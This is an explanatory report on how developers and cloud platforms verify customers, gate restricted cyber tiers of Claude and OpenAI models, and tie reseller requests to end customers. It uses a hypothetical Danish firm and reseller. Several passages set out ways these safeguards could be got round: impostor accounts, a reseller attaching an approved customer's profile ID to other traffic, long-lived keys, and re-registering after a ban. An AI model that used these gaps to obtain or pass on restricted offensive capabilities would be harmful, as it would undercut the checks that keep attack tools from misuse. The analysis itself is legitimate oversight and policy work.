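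Pellworth can start using Claude in Bedrock the same afternoon. If it uses bedrock-runtime, a founder types the firm's name and website into the form and ticks "external" for its users. AWS learns that Pellworth has clients but not who they are. Google Cloud is just as quick if Pellworth has a billing account there. Pellworth may be unable to use Foundry, because a firm of 25 people may well not have an enterprise agreement.

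If OpenAI asks Pellworth to verify directly, one founder needs a passport and the firm's Danish registration details. If that founder has already used the passport to verify a personal account, someone else at the firm has to do it.

The table shows what the documented steps would leave each company with, apart from anything it finds out by monitoring requests.

| Route | What the cloud platform knows | What the developer knows | Proof of identity? | Evidence from |
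|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, direct from Anthropic | Nothing | Account details; ID and company registration number if Anthropic asks | Only if Anthropic asks | Aug 2026 |
| Claude in Bedrock, bedrock-runtime | Account and payment details, plus the form's answers | Unclear whether it receives the form | No | July 2026 |
| Claude in Bedrock, bedrock-mantle | Account and payment details | Nothing documented | No | July 2026 |
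| Claude Platform on AWS | Account and payment details | Owner's email address, firm's name, entity type, country and intended use | No | Nov 2026 |
| Claude in Foundry, if eligible | Subscription type, billing country, payment details and industry | Account identifiers, usage and billing data | None documented | June and Nov 2026 |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Account, project and billing details | Nothing documented | No | Nov 2026 |
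| OpenAI model, direct, after both verifications | Nothing | Legal name, address, intended use, any documents requested and one person's ID | Yes | Oct 2026 |
| OpenAI model in Bedrock | Account and payment details | Nothing documented | No | July and Sept 2026 |
| GPT-5 on Azure | Account details, company address and planned use | Nothing documented | None documented | 2025 |

Suppose an impostor opens a new AWS account with their own card and enters Pellworth's name and website in the form. Nothing in AWS's published steps would expose the lie. For Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic also sends a setup link to the organisation owner's email address, but it doesn't say that the address has to belong to the firm's own domain. OpenAI might require official documents and proof that Pellworth had authorised the impostor.

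### Are enterprise cloud accounts better known?

Cloud platforms often know their business customers well. If a company has run its payroll and website on AWS for years, AWS has its payment and login records, and an AWS sales representative may have met its staff. The company also has a lot to lose if AWS closes its account. A model developer that sells the same company an API key may have only an email address and a card number. Microsoft's enterprise rule for Claude is the best evidence for this argument, because it made access depend on being an enterprise customer. The rule would also have been a serious obstacle for someone with a stolen card and an invented company.

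However, AWS and Google Cloud don't set such a condition for ordinary models. Google Cloud lets people create an account as part of the setup for Claude, and AWS requires a valid payment method but no minimum account age or previous spending. Someone who wants to misuse a model will look for the easiest account to open or try to take over an existing one, so it doesn't help much that the average customer is a well-known company.

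A platform may know little about a customer's new use of its services, even after serving that customer for years. For example, AWS could know that Pellworth has paid for web hosting every month for six years without knowing that Pellworth now tests other companies' software.

Cloud platforms probably know their enterprise customers better than other customers, on average, and Microsoft's June 2026 rule made that difference relevant for Claude in Foundry. Under their published steps, Bedrock and Google Cloud would admit a firm that signed up that morning on almost the same evidence as one they had known for a decade.

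## How restricted access tiers work on cloud platforms

A new customer can start using an ordinary Claude model in Amazon Bedrock the same day, but can't get a version of Claude or GPT that will help break into computer systems without approval. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets those capabilities, even when AWS or Google Cloud runs the model, and none of their current procedures lets a cloud platform admit a customer the developer hasn't approved. The developers' access tiers therefore mostly still work when another company serves the model. They are weaker after approval, because the approval belongs to an account, and the account's staff and owners can change.

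To test how much each tier allows, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of 10 challenges in which a model plans and carries out a multistage cyber operation, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three cyber tiers, blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the next tier up, no attempts were blocked and 34 succeeded. If a platform gave Red Team Access to the wrong account, whoever controlled that account would have a model that succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts at these operations. This was Anthropic's own evaluation, as ENTER.CO's *Claude ciberseguridad* pointed out, and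 it doesn't measure success against real systems.

### Claude Mythos and the allow-list

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave organisations that secure critical software access to the model before similar models became widely available. All three cloud platforms offered it, but only to selected customers.

AWS restricted Claude Mythos Preview to an allow-list of named accounts. There was no application form. AWS's account team would contact the organisations on the list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). For Google Cloud, Gerstenhaber's *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) announced a private preview for a select group of customers. Microsoft gave priority to defensive cybersecurity and applied Anthropic's terms, according to its *Claude Mythos Preview (gated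 research preview)* (2026).

None of these announcements states who chose the organisations. AWS wrote that it and Anthropic were prioritising internet-critical companies and open-source maintainers, which suggests that they chose at least some of them together. Anthropic ran Glasswing, so it could presumably refuse anyone. The arrangement suited a small group, because the companies could discuss each organisation individually and an AWS account manager might already know it. Other organisations had no application form to fill in, so they never received a refusal that they could contest.

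Early approvals have carried over as models and access tiers changed. When Mythos 5 came out in June, AWS offered it to customers who already had Mythos Preview. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into its highest cyber tier without requiring new approval for the models they were already using. An organisation could therefore still have access in December because it was approved in April for an earlier model.

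The US government can also end an approval. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). It didn't say why it couldn't exclude only foreign nationals, but a likely reason is that neither Anthropic nor the cloud platforms knew the nationality of everyone using their customers' accounts. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to an Anthropic notice quoted by Willison (2026).

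Most plausibly, Anthropic decides who qualifies for restricted Mythos models on Amazon Bedrock, and AWS enforces the restriction. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs customers who want the newest Mythos model to Anthropic's own verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for life sciences. However, Anthropic's Bedrock documentation says that Amazon Bedrock sets the access criteria for each Claude model, which taken alone would mean that AWS decides. By November, the same documentation labelled Mythos 5.1 "verification required", as it did Mythos 5. AWS's *Claude Mythos 5*, as of 11 November, describes access as limited and requires customers to share data with the model's provider, but doesn't explain who verifies them.

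### The Cyber Verification Program

A platform can restrict Mythos fairly simply by refusing requests for that model from any account that isn't on a list. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (CVP) is harder to enforce because approved and unapproved customers can call the same Opus or Sonnet model. The safeguards have to be looser for approved accounts, so the system that applies them must be able to identify which accounts Anthropic has approved.

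Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* (as of 17 July 2026) describes the original programme. The safeguards blocked some requests from everyone, such as those to develop ransomware. They also blocked work that both attackers and defenders do, such as exploiting a vulnerability, unless the customer was in the CVP.

At that time, the CVP was not available on Bedrock or on Google Cloud's platform, which Anthropic still called Vertex AI. Foundry customers could apply by entering their Azure tenant and subscription identifiers in a form. This difference matches who ran the model. Foundry was the only one of the three platforms where Anthropic operated the service, and so the only one where it could adjust the safeguards itself.

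NopSec, a security company, contradicts this account. In an announcement online by 24 August, it said Anthropic had accepted it into the CVP through its use of Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic may have made an exception, or the approval may have covered only Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates. A vendor's announcement is not enough to show that the programme was generally open on Bedrock.

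Anthropic said on 21 August 2026, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, that it would extend the programme to Mythos within weeks. It did so on 6 October, when it combined Glasswing and the old CVP into one programme with three tiers, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission. Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applicants with the US government.

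The relaunch opened the CVP to Google Cloud customers, but most Bedrock customers still couldn't join. The table shows the changes across the July page and two later versions of the programme's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as of 24 October and 2 December.

| Route | 17 July 2026 | 24 October 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic | Available, one level | Available, three tiers | Available; the tiers depend on the customer's plan |
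| Claude Platform on AWS | Not listed | After linking an AWS account | All tiers, after linking an account |
| Claude in Bedrock | Not available | Only with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards or a data retention exemption | All tiers in principle, on the same conditions |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Not available | After linking a project and turning on data sharing | All tiers, after the same steps |
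| Claude in Foundry | Available through a form | After linking an Azure subscription | All tiers, after linking a subscription |

Anthropic gives two conditions for Bedrock in the December version. In the table of platforms, it requires Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a planned system that will let eligible customers keep monitoring data in their own cloud storage. In the answers to common questions, it says only organisations with a data retention exemption can join for now. The two conditions are compatible because the system wasn't yet available in December, so the exemption was the only way to qualify.

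Most Bedrock customers can't get the CVP tier because, according to Anthropic, Bedrock doesn't support human review of automated safety flags, which the CVP requires by default. Anthropic withheld the tier instead of offering a weaker version on Bedrock. This is the clearest evidence that the conditions of its tiers still apply on cloud platforms, though many legitimate security teams on Bedrock have to get access another way.

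### How an approval reaches a cloud account

Suppose Pellworth Security, the hypothetical Danish testing firm, wants Red Team Access for Claude on Google Cloud. Under the December procedure, Pellworth applies to Anthropic, not Google. An administrator creates a free Anthropic account, signs in to Anthropic's Verification Portal and enters the identifier of Pellworth's Google Cloud project. The portal then shows a command, which the applicant runs inside the project to prove that they administer it. On AWS, the applicant proves this by creating a special role in the AWS account.

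Pellworth then goes through Anthropic's business and identity verification, which ordinary access to Claude on Google Cloud doesn't require. It must also show that it does the work it describes. If it has no industry accreditation or similar credential, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and recent evidence of work for a client. An impostor who had only a copy of the company's registration details would struggle to produce all of this evidence.

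Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though reviews were taking longer in December. If Anthropic approves Pellworth, Pellworth's administrator turns on the tier for the linked project, accepts an extra safety addendum on Google Cloud and enables data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. Access to Mythos begins about five business days after approval. A customer with a committed contract must also fill in a short form and accept a private offer in the cloud marketplace.

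A customer can link up to 10 AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects. Anthropic's first-time-use form on Bedrock can cover many more, since one management account can complete it for hundreds of others. Linking also lets Anthropic connect a particular cloud account to a verified company, which it usually can't do when another company runs Claude.

But the link proves only that someone controls the account. If an impostor passed Anthropic's checks in Pellworth's name, they could link a cloud account they had opened themselves. Google might already have another account in Pellworth's name, but Anthropic describes no step in which it asks Google to compare records.

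Anthropic also considers factors that an ordinary sign-up doesn't cover. In October, it listed the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Anthropic could therefore ask who owns Pellworth, but it doesn't include ownership records in the documents it tells applicants to prepare.

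Pellworth's approval covers only work on its own systems, so the company needs a separate approval for client work. Its staff could use Claude and give clients a finished report. Approval for the web tool is harder to get because in December Anthropic accepted customer products only for Defense Access, and only if the customer couldn't direct the model or see its raw output.

### Changes after Anthropic's approval

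Pellworth can add staff without applying again, up to 75 people for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. Everyone must belong to the team named in the application. In its own console, Anthropic counts the people with access, and if a company exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the tier. Anthropic doesn't describe a similar count for linked Google Cloud projects, where the customer's administrator decides which employees can call Claude. Anthropic may therefore have to trust the administrator to keep other staff out.

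Former employees are another risk, especially if they keep a copy of an API key. In Anthropic's console, Defense Access customers can use only API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use API keys at all. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys in the console. Bedrock is more permissive by default. According to Anthropic, a long-term Bedrock token works until its expiration date, or indefinitely if it has none, although an administrator can block such tokens.

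AWS's sample instructions for Mythos 5 tell the customer to generate a long-term key. The instructions may be standard text that AWS puts on many model cards, and Mythos 5 predates the October tiers. But an employee who followed them would create the kind of credential Anthropic is trying to get rid of.

After approval, companies can also link new cloud accounts without applying again. If Pellworth bought another firm, it could link that firm's AWS account to its own Anthropic organisation and turn on the tier. If an investment fund bought Pellworth, the account numbers would stay the same and the links would presumably keep working. Anthropic doesn't mention a renewal date or a duty to report new owners on its help page, though the programme's terms may include either. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, but a change of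 ownership wouldn't look like misuse.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI calls its programme Trusted Access for Cyber or, more recently, Daybreak Access. The programme has two levels. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI lleva los modelos de ciberseguridad Daybreak a Amazon Bedrock*, Daybreak Blue gives customers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adapted to defensive work, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6 Cyber. A customer with an older Trusted Access approval needs separate approval for Daybreak Red.

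AWS customers apply to OpenAI with details of their identity, organisation and intended use. If OpenAI approves them, AWS gives them access to the models in the Bedrock console or through the bedrock-mantle endpoint. Neither company explains how OpenAI tells AWS which accounts to admit, or how quickly AWS admits them.

OpenAI added its models to Bedrock in stages. AWS added two cyber models on 11 August 2026, but on 20 August OpenAI said that an older one, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was not generally available through Bedrock, Azure or any other cloud platform. On 1 December, OpenAI announced that eligible AWS customers could use GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red, with GPT-6.2 Cyber to follow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the aim was to release cyber models on OpenAI's own service and Bedrock on the same day, according to ITWeb's *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security*.

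OpenAI also offered up to $25 million in AWS credits, enough to give 500 eligible customers in essential services $50,000 each. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI und AWS* reported that OpenAI checks eligibility for Daybreak and for the credits separately. In June, OpenAI had already told customers that a purchase or contract wouldn't guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### The terms of Trusted Access

The programme has its own addendum to the customer's agreement with OpenAI. As of 8 August 2026, the addendum's English text appears in OpenAI's *Mohon Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Malay version of its application page. Customers who use the programme on Bedrock accept the addendum along with OpenAI's services agreement for Bedrock. After submitting the form, applicants go through a government ID check and provide basic information about the business.

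Customers must tell OpenAI about material changes to the information in the form, and failing to do so is a material breach. This is a stronger duty than Anthropic's ordinary Bedrock terms contain. But a change of owner might still go unreported, because the duty covers only what the form asked for.

The addendum defines "Approved Access Credentials" as the organisation ID, API keys and individual user IDs that OpenAI has approved. The customer may give access only to its own staff who need it, may not share the credentials with third parties, and is responsible for everything anyone does with them. It also needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell access to the capabilities. Without the consent requirement, Pellworth could keep its key secret but let clients send hacking requests through a website.

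These definitions fit OpenAI's own API better than Bedrock. A Bedrock customer may not have an OpenAI organisation, and the list of approved credentials doesn't include an AWS account number. OpenAI could treat Bedrock keys as approved API keys, or describe the AWS account in its approval notice or its Bedrock agreement. If it does neither, a customer accused of sharing access could argue that the credentials it shared were never "approved".

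The addendum also includes an indemnity for third-party claims against OpenAI that arise from use of the approved credentials in breach of the addendum. Like Anthropic's, the indemnity has no cap, because the main agreement's liability limits don't apply to the addendum. Government bodies that can't legally agree to an indemnity are exempt.

OpenAI applies stricter terms to Government Trusted Access for Cyber. Approved users may do only defensive work that supports an approved government mission, government systems or infrastructure that a government has validated for protection. They can't use the access for offensive operations, ordinary corporate security, commercial products, resale or customer traffic. A contractor given access to protect a ministry's network, for example, can't use it to protect its own offices. The ordinary terms allow resale with written consent, but the government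 terms contain no such exception.

OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. In August it removed Daybreak Blue from some individual accounts, acknowledging a technical problem in its verification process. It invited affected users to apply again but didn't promise to restore their access, and the verification process offered no appeals. OpenAI didn't say whether any of these users were on a cloud platform. But a platform that relies on the developer's approval would repeat such an error, and would have to remove the affected accounts when the developer found it.

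### Azure

There is no documented way to use Daybreak through Azure. The addendum includes terms for Bedrock but doesn't mention Azure, and OpenAI's December announcement covers only AWS. In August, OpenAI advised contacting one of its account teams about using GPT-5.5-Cyber through a cloud provider, so private arrangements are possible.

The contracts may partly explain the difference. OpenAI can attach an addendum on Bedrock because it sells its closed models there itself. On Azure, Microsoft is the seller, so it would have to add the same restrictions to its own terms or require customers to sign a separate agreement with OpenAI. Microsoft could also run its own check, as it did for GPT-5 in 2025.

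### One decision or two

The table compares who controls each step.

| Case | Who receives the application | Who decides | Who switches access on | What the approval attaches to | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on Bedrock, April 2026 | No open application | Probably Anthropic and AWS | Probably AWS | An organisation on the allow-list | Not stated; the US government forced a suspension of its successor |
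| CVP in Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS, December 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | Customer's administrator, in Anthropic's portal | Anthropic organisation and linked cloud account | Anthropic |
| CVP on Google Cloud's Agent Platform, December 2026 | Anthropic | The same | Customer's administrator, in Anthropic's portal and on Google Cloud | Anthropic organisation and linked project | Anthropic |
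| Daybreak on Bedrock, August to December 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | AWS | Credentials approved by OpenAI; link to the AWS account not described | OpenAI; AWS under its own terms |
| GPT-5 on Azure, 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Not stated | Not stated |

When the developer alone decides who gets access, customers face the same standard wherever they buy the model, and a rejected firm can't get it through another cloud. But this also gives the developer a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A security firm that OpenAI wrongly rejects can't appeal and could lose work to an approved competitor.

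AWS doesn't describe any review of Daybreak customers beyond OpenAI's. As documented, OpenAI makes the decision and AWS only carries out a technical step, so an impostor who fooled OpenAI would probably need only a working AWS account. Each company might also assume that the other is watching for changes in the customer's staff or ownership. Requiring AWS to agree as well could catch mistakes if AWS did its own check. For example, OpenAI might have Pellworth's documents while AWS has six years of payments from the firm, and a brand-new AWS account in Pellworth's name would look suspicious next to the old one.

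If the platform decides who gets access, as Microsoft did for GPT-5, it can use what it knows about the account and doesn't have to send the customer elsewhere. But platforms may set different standards, so a customer rejected by one could apply to a more lenient one, unless the developer sets a minimum standard or the platforms share their refusals.

All these arrangements can also fail when one company's decision is slow to reach another's systems. An honest firm that waits five extra business days for Mythos loses a week of work. Slow withdrawal of access is more dangerous, because the customer may keep a capability the developer has already decided it shouldn't have. In October, Anthropic warned that when Bedrock customers turn on a tier, changes "can take some time to reach the account". It didn't say how long, or whether removing a tier takes as long as adding one.

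## How a reseller can identify its own customers to the developer

A company with its own cloud account can link it to Anthropic, but a company that buys Claude from a reseller may have nothing to link, because the reseller sends all its customers' requests under its own key. Anthropic needs another way to tell these customers apart before it can give one of them extra access or cut one off.

Anthropic launched user profiles on 20 October 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). A user profile is a record that a platform or reseller creates with Anthropic for one of its own customers. OpenAI has a simpler tool, the safety identifier. Both tools allow attribution, which means marking each request with an identifier for the end customer it serves, but only Anthropic's is also linked to a check of that customer's identity.

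### One request from Pellworth

Suppose Pellworth Security buys Claude from Kestrup, a hypothetical reseller with 500 customers and Anthropic's permission to resell. Kestrup first registers Pellworth with Anthropic. The table shows invented values for the fields in Anthropic's *Create User Profile* as of 2 December 2026.

| Field | What Kestrup enters | What it tells Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| `access_type` | `passthrough` | Kestrup resells Claude to this company |
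| `name` | Pellworth Security | The company's real name |
| `country` | DK | Pellworth is in Denmark |
| `entity_type` | `business` | Pellworth is a business |
| `onboarded_at` | 2026-11-12T09:30:00Z | When Pellworth became Kestrup's customer |
| `account_status` | `active` | Pellworth's account is open |
| `reference_id` | kes_0417 | Kestrup's own number for Pellworth |
| `name_hash`, `email_hash` | Left empty | Hashed versions of the name and email address |

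A hash is a fixed-length code computed from a piece of text. If two resellers hashed the same email address in the same way, they would get the same code, and Anthropic could notice a shared customer without receiving the address. This only partially protects the customer, because anyone who already has a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches.

The other access type is "application", for an individual who uses a product built on Claude. If Pellworth bought directly from Anthropic, it could create an application profile for each client of its web tool. Anthropic's sample profile combines "application" with the entity type "business", so the type presumably covers companies too.

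Anthropic responds to the registration with an ID that begins with "uprof_". If a Pellworth employee then asks Claude to look for weaknesses in a login page, Kestrup's server forwards the request with Kestrup's API key and puts Pellworth's ID in the `anthropic-user-profile-id` header, a labelled line sent with the request. Anthropic can then see from the key that the request came through Kestrup and from the ID that it was for Pellworth.

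If Anthropic finds misuse, it can restrict or ban Pellworth's profile without affecting Kestrup's other 499 customers. Since 21 October, Kestrup has been able to look up which of its profiles Anthropic has restricted or banned. Anthropic can also notify Kestrup automatically when a restriction starts or ends, but this feature is in beta and Kestrup has to request it.

Anthropic still wouldn't know which of Pellworth's clients had uploaded the code. Its documentation describes attaching one profile to a request, and here that profile is Pellworth's. Kestrup could also register Pellworth's clients, but Pellworth would have to tell Kestrup who they were and which client each request was for.

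### Applying for a trust grant

A profile also shows any trust grants, which are approvals that Anthropic gives to that end customer. Anthropic's sample shows one called "cyber". Kestrup can't award it, so it requests a link from Anthropic and sends it to Pellworth, which uses the link to apply through Anthropic's Verification Portal. As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic's *User Profiles* describes one kind of link for general use and another, the enrolment URL, for Claude Platform on AWS. The enrolment URL expires after a set time.

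Pellworth's grant is then "pending", "active" or "rejected". Kestrup can see this status, but Anthropic's *List User Profiles* doesn't include a reason for rejection, an approval date or an expiry date. It advises platforms to read the status itself rather than rely on the profile's "last modified" date, which doesn't always change when a status does.

This arrangement lets Pellworth give its founders' identity documents to Anthropic without showing them to Kestrup, and it prevents Kestrup from skipping checks on a customer it wants to keep. Anthropic can also approve one customer without loosening the safeguards for the rest.

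However, the approval is tied less closely to Pellworth's requests than it would be in a direct sale. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a direct customer's approval goes to its organisation, and an administrator assigns it to workspaces, which are separate areas with their own members and credentials. A request must use a credential for one of those workspaces to be covered. With user profiles, the credential belongs to Kestrup, and Kestrup's software chooses which profile ID to attach to each request.

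If Kestrup attached Pellworth's ID to another customer's requests, by mistake or for a fee, Anthropic would presumably treat that customer as approved. A sudden change in the volume or type of requests might reveal the swap. Pellworth could prevent it by signing each request with a secret key that Kestrup didn't have. Anthropic's reference pages for user profiles don't describe such a signature, so Anthropic has to trust Kestrup to match requests to customers, even after verifying Pellworth.

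### What Anthropic takes on trust

Anthropic says it does not verify the details in `external_user_details`, the group of fields that includes the country, entity type and onboarding date. It also has little to compare them with. Pellworth's requests reach Anthropic from Kestrup's servers, so their IP address would normally show Kestrup's location rather than Pellworth's. Kestrup could enter "DK" for a customer in any country.

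Kestrup could also leave every field blank, since all of them are optional. Anthropic's sample Ruby code creates a profile with none of them filled in. An empty profile still lets Anthropic group one customer's requests together, but it doesn't identify the customer. If Kestrup leaves out the access type, Anthropic records "application" by default, so a reseller that overlooks this field would register companies as individual users of a product.

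In the 7 June 2026 version of *Create User Profile*, when the system was in beta, Anthropic sorted customers into "external", "resold" and "internal", and required a reseller to give the company's name for any profile marked "resold". By December the name was optional for everyone, and Anthropic asked for a resale customer's name only "where known". Anthropic doesn't explain the change in the later version. The new wording allows for a reseller that doesn't know which companies it sells to, perhaps because it asks them only for an email address and a card.

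The December version is weaker in some ways, but it has dedicated fields for the customer's country, entity type and onboarding date that the June version lacked. These details can help even when nobody has checked them. A request for exploit code looks more worrying from an account that a reseller opened yesterday than from one it has had for three years. If a reseller lists a customer's country as one where Anthropic doesn't allow its models, Anthropic has a reason to act.

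A banned customer might also come back under a new profile. Anthropic doesn't require the reseller's reference numbers to be unique, so Kestrup could register Pellworth twice. Anthropic could spot the duplicate if Kestrup supplied Pellworth's name or a hashed email address both times. Without either, Anthropic would depend on Kestrup to keep Pellworth out.

### Profiles on the cloud platforms

Whether a reseller can use profiles on Amazon Bedrock depends on the endpoint. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*, in a version that includes the November 2026 models, lists user profiles as supported on "some models" without naming them. The reseller has to use InvokeModel, one of the endpoint's two request methods, and put the profile ID in the request body.

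Anthropic doesn't list user profiles among the supported features for Bedrock's other endpoint, bedrock-mantle. AWS doesn't require Anthropic's use form there either. A reseller that buys through bedrock-mantle therefore has no documented way to tell Anthropic who its customers are.

Even on bedrock-runtime, where AWS runs the model, Anthropic doesn't say whether AWS passes the ID on or who would enforce a ban. AWS's service terms may allow it to share the ID as information about use, but they don't require it to. Claude Platform on AWS is simpler because Anthropic runs the model and receives the requests itself.

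As of 2 December, a later version of Anthropic's *User Profiles* included beta controls for setting an individual profile's encryption keys and storage locations on Google Cloud's Agent Platform. A reseller could presumably use them to keep one customer's data separate from another's. These controls cover data storage, and don't establish that Google attributes requests to end customers or checks who those customers are.

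### OpenAI's safety identifiers

OpenAI asks for much less information. The platform sends a safety identifier, a string that stands for one end user and stays the same across that user's requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the person's username or email address so that OpenAI receives nothing that identifies them. For visitors who haven't logged in, the platform can send a session ID, though a visitor who starts a new session would probably get a new one.

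Safety identifiers are optional, but OpenAI's *Safety checks* (undated) gives platforms a good reason to use them. OpenAI classifies requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. When a platform supplies identifiers, OpenAI can act against the individual user first. It may hold back a suspicious user's answer until it has run further checks, or block the identifier completely when it is highly confident that the user broke its rules. It applies these restrictions to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

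OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. If it blocks an honest user by mistake, that user can return only if the platform issues a new identifier, and an attacker can return the same way. OpenAI therefore tells platforms to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations, even if it sends an identifier with every request.

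| | Anthropic's user profiles | OpenAI's safety identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| What the reseller sends | An ID, plus any details it chooses to register | An ID only |
| Does the developer ask for the customer's name? | Yes, but it is optional | No; it asks platforms to avoid identifying information |
| Who checks the customer? | Anthropic, if the customer applies for a trust grant | Nobody, as part of this system |
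| Can the developer lift a block? | Yes | Not currently |
| Evidence from | Oct to Dec 2026 | Undated |

There is less evidence about how Microsoft and Google handle end-customer identifiers. The clearest comes from Vercel, a web hosting company whose AI Gateway is an aggregator. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* stated, as of 8 September 2026, that customers could attach an anonymous ID to a request and Vercel would forward it to whichever company served the model. Vercel sent the ID as a safety identifier for OpenAI models, including those on Azure and Bedrock, and in the `metadata.user_id` field for Claude models, including those on Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform.

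Vercel's account suggests that a reseller can send an ID by these routes, but it doesn't indicate that Microsoft or Google reads the ID or passes it to the developer. If OpenAI blocked a user on its own service, the same user might still be able to reach the same model through Azure.

An aggregator's customers may have their own end users. According to a mirrored copy of its documentation, the aggregator OpenRouter incorporates the ID a customer assigns to each end user into a hashed identity, which it sends to model providers that require one. If the customer supplies no IDs, all its users share a single identity, and one user's violation can affect the customer's whole account.

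### Attribution without verification

Attribution and verification solve different problems, and a reseller can do either without the other. Suppose one of Kestrup's customers sends 40 requests that each look harmless but together amount to planning an attack. If all 500 customers share one key and their requests carry no customer identifier, those 40 are mixed in with everyone else's. With an identifier, Anthropic can see that they came from the same customer and suspend that customer without knowing its name.

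Anthropic would need the customer's name, not just an identifier, to find out whether the same person had accounts at other resellers, whether a sanctioned company owned the customer, or whom to report to the police. It could ask Kestrup who was behind the identifier, but Kestrup could only answer if it had collected and kept that information. Someone who opened five accounts at Kestrup with five email addresses would have five identifiers, each with a clean record.

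Suppose Kestrup checks every customer's passport and company registration but sends all requests under its own key without customer identifiers. Anthropic still can't tell which customer sent the 40 requests. It would have to either give Kestrup the times of the requests and wait for it to search its logs, or suspend Kestrup and cut off 499 customers who had done nothing wrong.

For a restricted access tier, Anthropic must both know that Pellworth is a genuine security firm and be able to recognise Pellworth's requests when they arrive. For ordinary access, attributing requests to a customer is enough to prevent a good deal of harm, and it requires only a stable ID from the reseller. Attribution works best against someone who can't easily open another account, so its effectiveness depends on how carefully the reseller checks new customers.

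### Why a reseller might withhold the details

Kestrup competes with Anthropic, which sells the same models directly. A full set of profiles would give Anthropic the names of Kestrup's customers, when each joined and how much each uses. An Anthropic salesperson could offer the 20 largest a discount to switch. The verification link adds to this risk because it puts Pellworth directly in touch with Anthropic.

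Kestrup's customers may object too. Some may have chosen an intermediary to keep their details from the developer, and others may have contracts that limit who can receive their data. Collecting and updating the details costs money, and a reseller that asks more questions than its competitors will probably lose some sign-ups.

Resellers with something to hide have the strongest reasons not to identify their customers. One that sells to companies in excluded countries would have to leave the customer's country blank or lie about it, and one that resells without permission won't create passthrough profiles that reveal this. A voluntary system therefore gets the best information from resellers whose customers are least likely to cause trouble.

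Protection from a general suspension is a substantial benefit for an honest reseller. If Kestrup earns €2 million a year from 500 customers, one unidentified attacker could put all of that revenue at risk, while losing an identified one would cost it €4,000 a year on average. Trust grants would also let Kestrup offer security firms capabilities that a reseller without profiles can't.

Neither benefit gives Kestrup much reason to supply real names. Anthropic can suspend a single customer even if that customer's profile is empty, and a customer who wants a trust grant can identify itself to Anthropic directly. Anthropic could make sharing names less risky for resellers by promising in its contracts with them to use the names only for safety and legal compliance, and to keep them from its sales staff. It could also accept hashed names for ordinary access and ask for the real name only when it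 investigates a customer. Or it could bring back the June rule and refuse to create a passthrough profile without a name, but a reseller could then enter a false name unless Anthropic sometimes asked for proof.

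## Aggregators, bring-your-own-key access and unauthorised resale

When Pellworth Security buys access to Claude from the aggregator OpenRouter in the ordinary way, it pays in advance. OpenRouter picks a company that runs the model, forwards each request using its own key and deducts the price from Pellworth's balance.

Pellworth can also give OpenRouter a key from its own Anthropic account. Anthropic then sees Pellworth, rather than OpenRouter, as the customer, so Anthropic's checks cover Pellworth only when it uses its own key.

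### What OpenRouter asks its customers

Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 31 August, a new customer may have to give an email address or other contact information. Customers must be at least 18, keep their details accurate and not invent an identity. They buy credit in advance, between $5 and $25,000 at a time, through Stripe or from a cryptocurrency wallet through Coinbase.

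OpenRouter may learn even less about a customer who pays from a cryptocurrency wallet than about one who pays by bank card. Coinbase may know who the payer is, but the terms include no statement that it shares this with OpenRouter. The customer also promises that the cryptocurrency isn't the proceeds of crime, but a criminal could lie about this.

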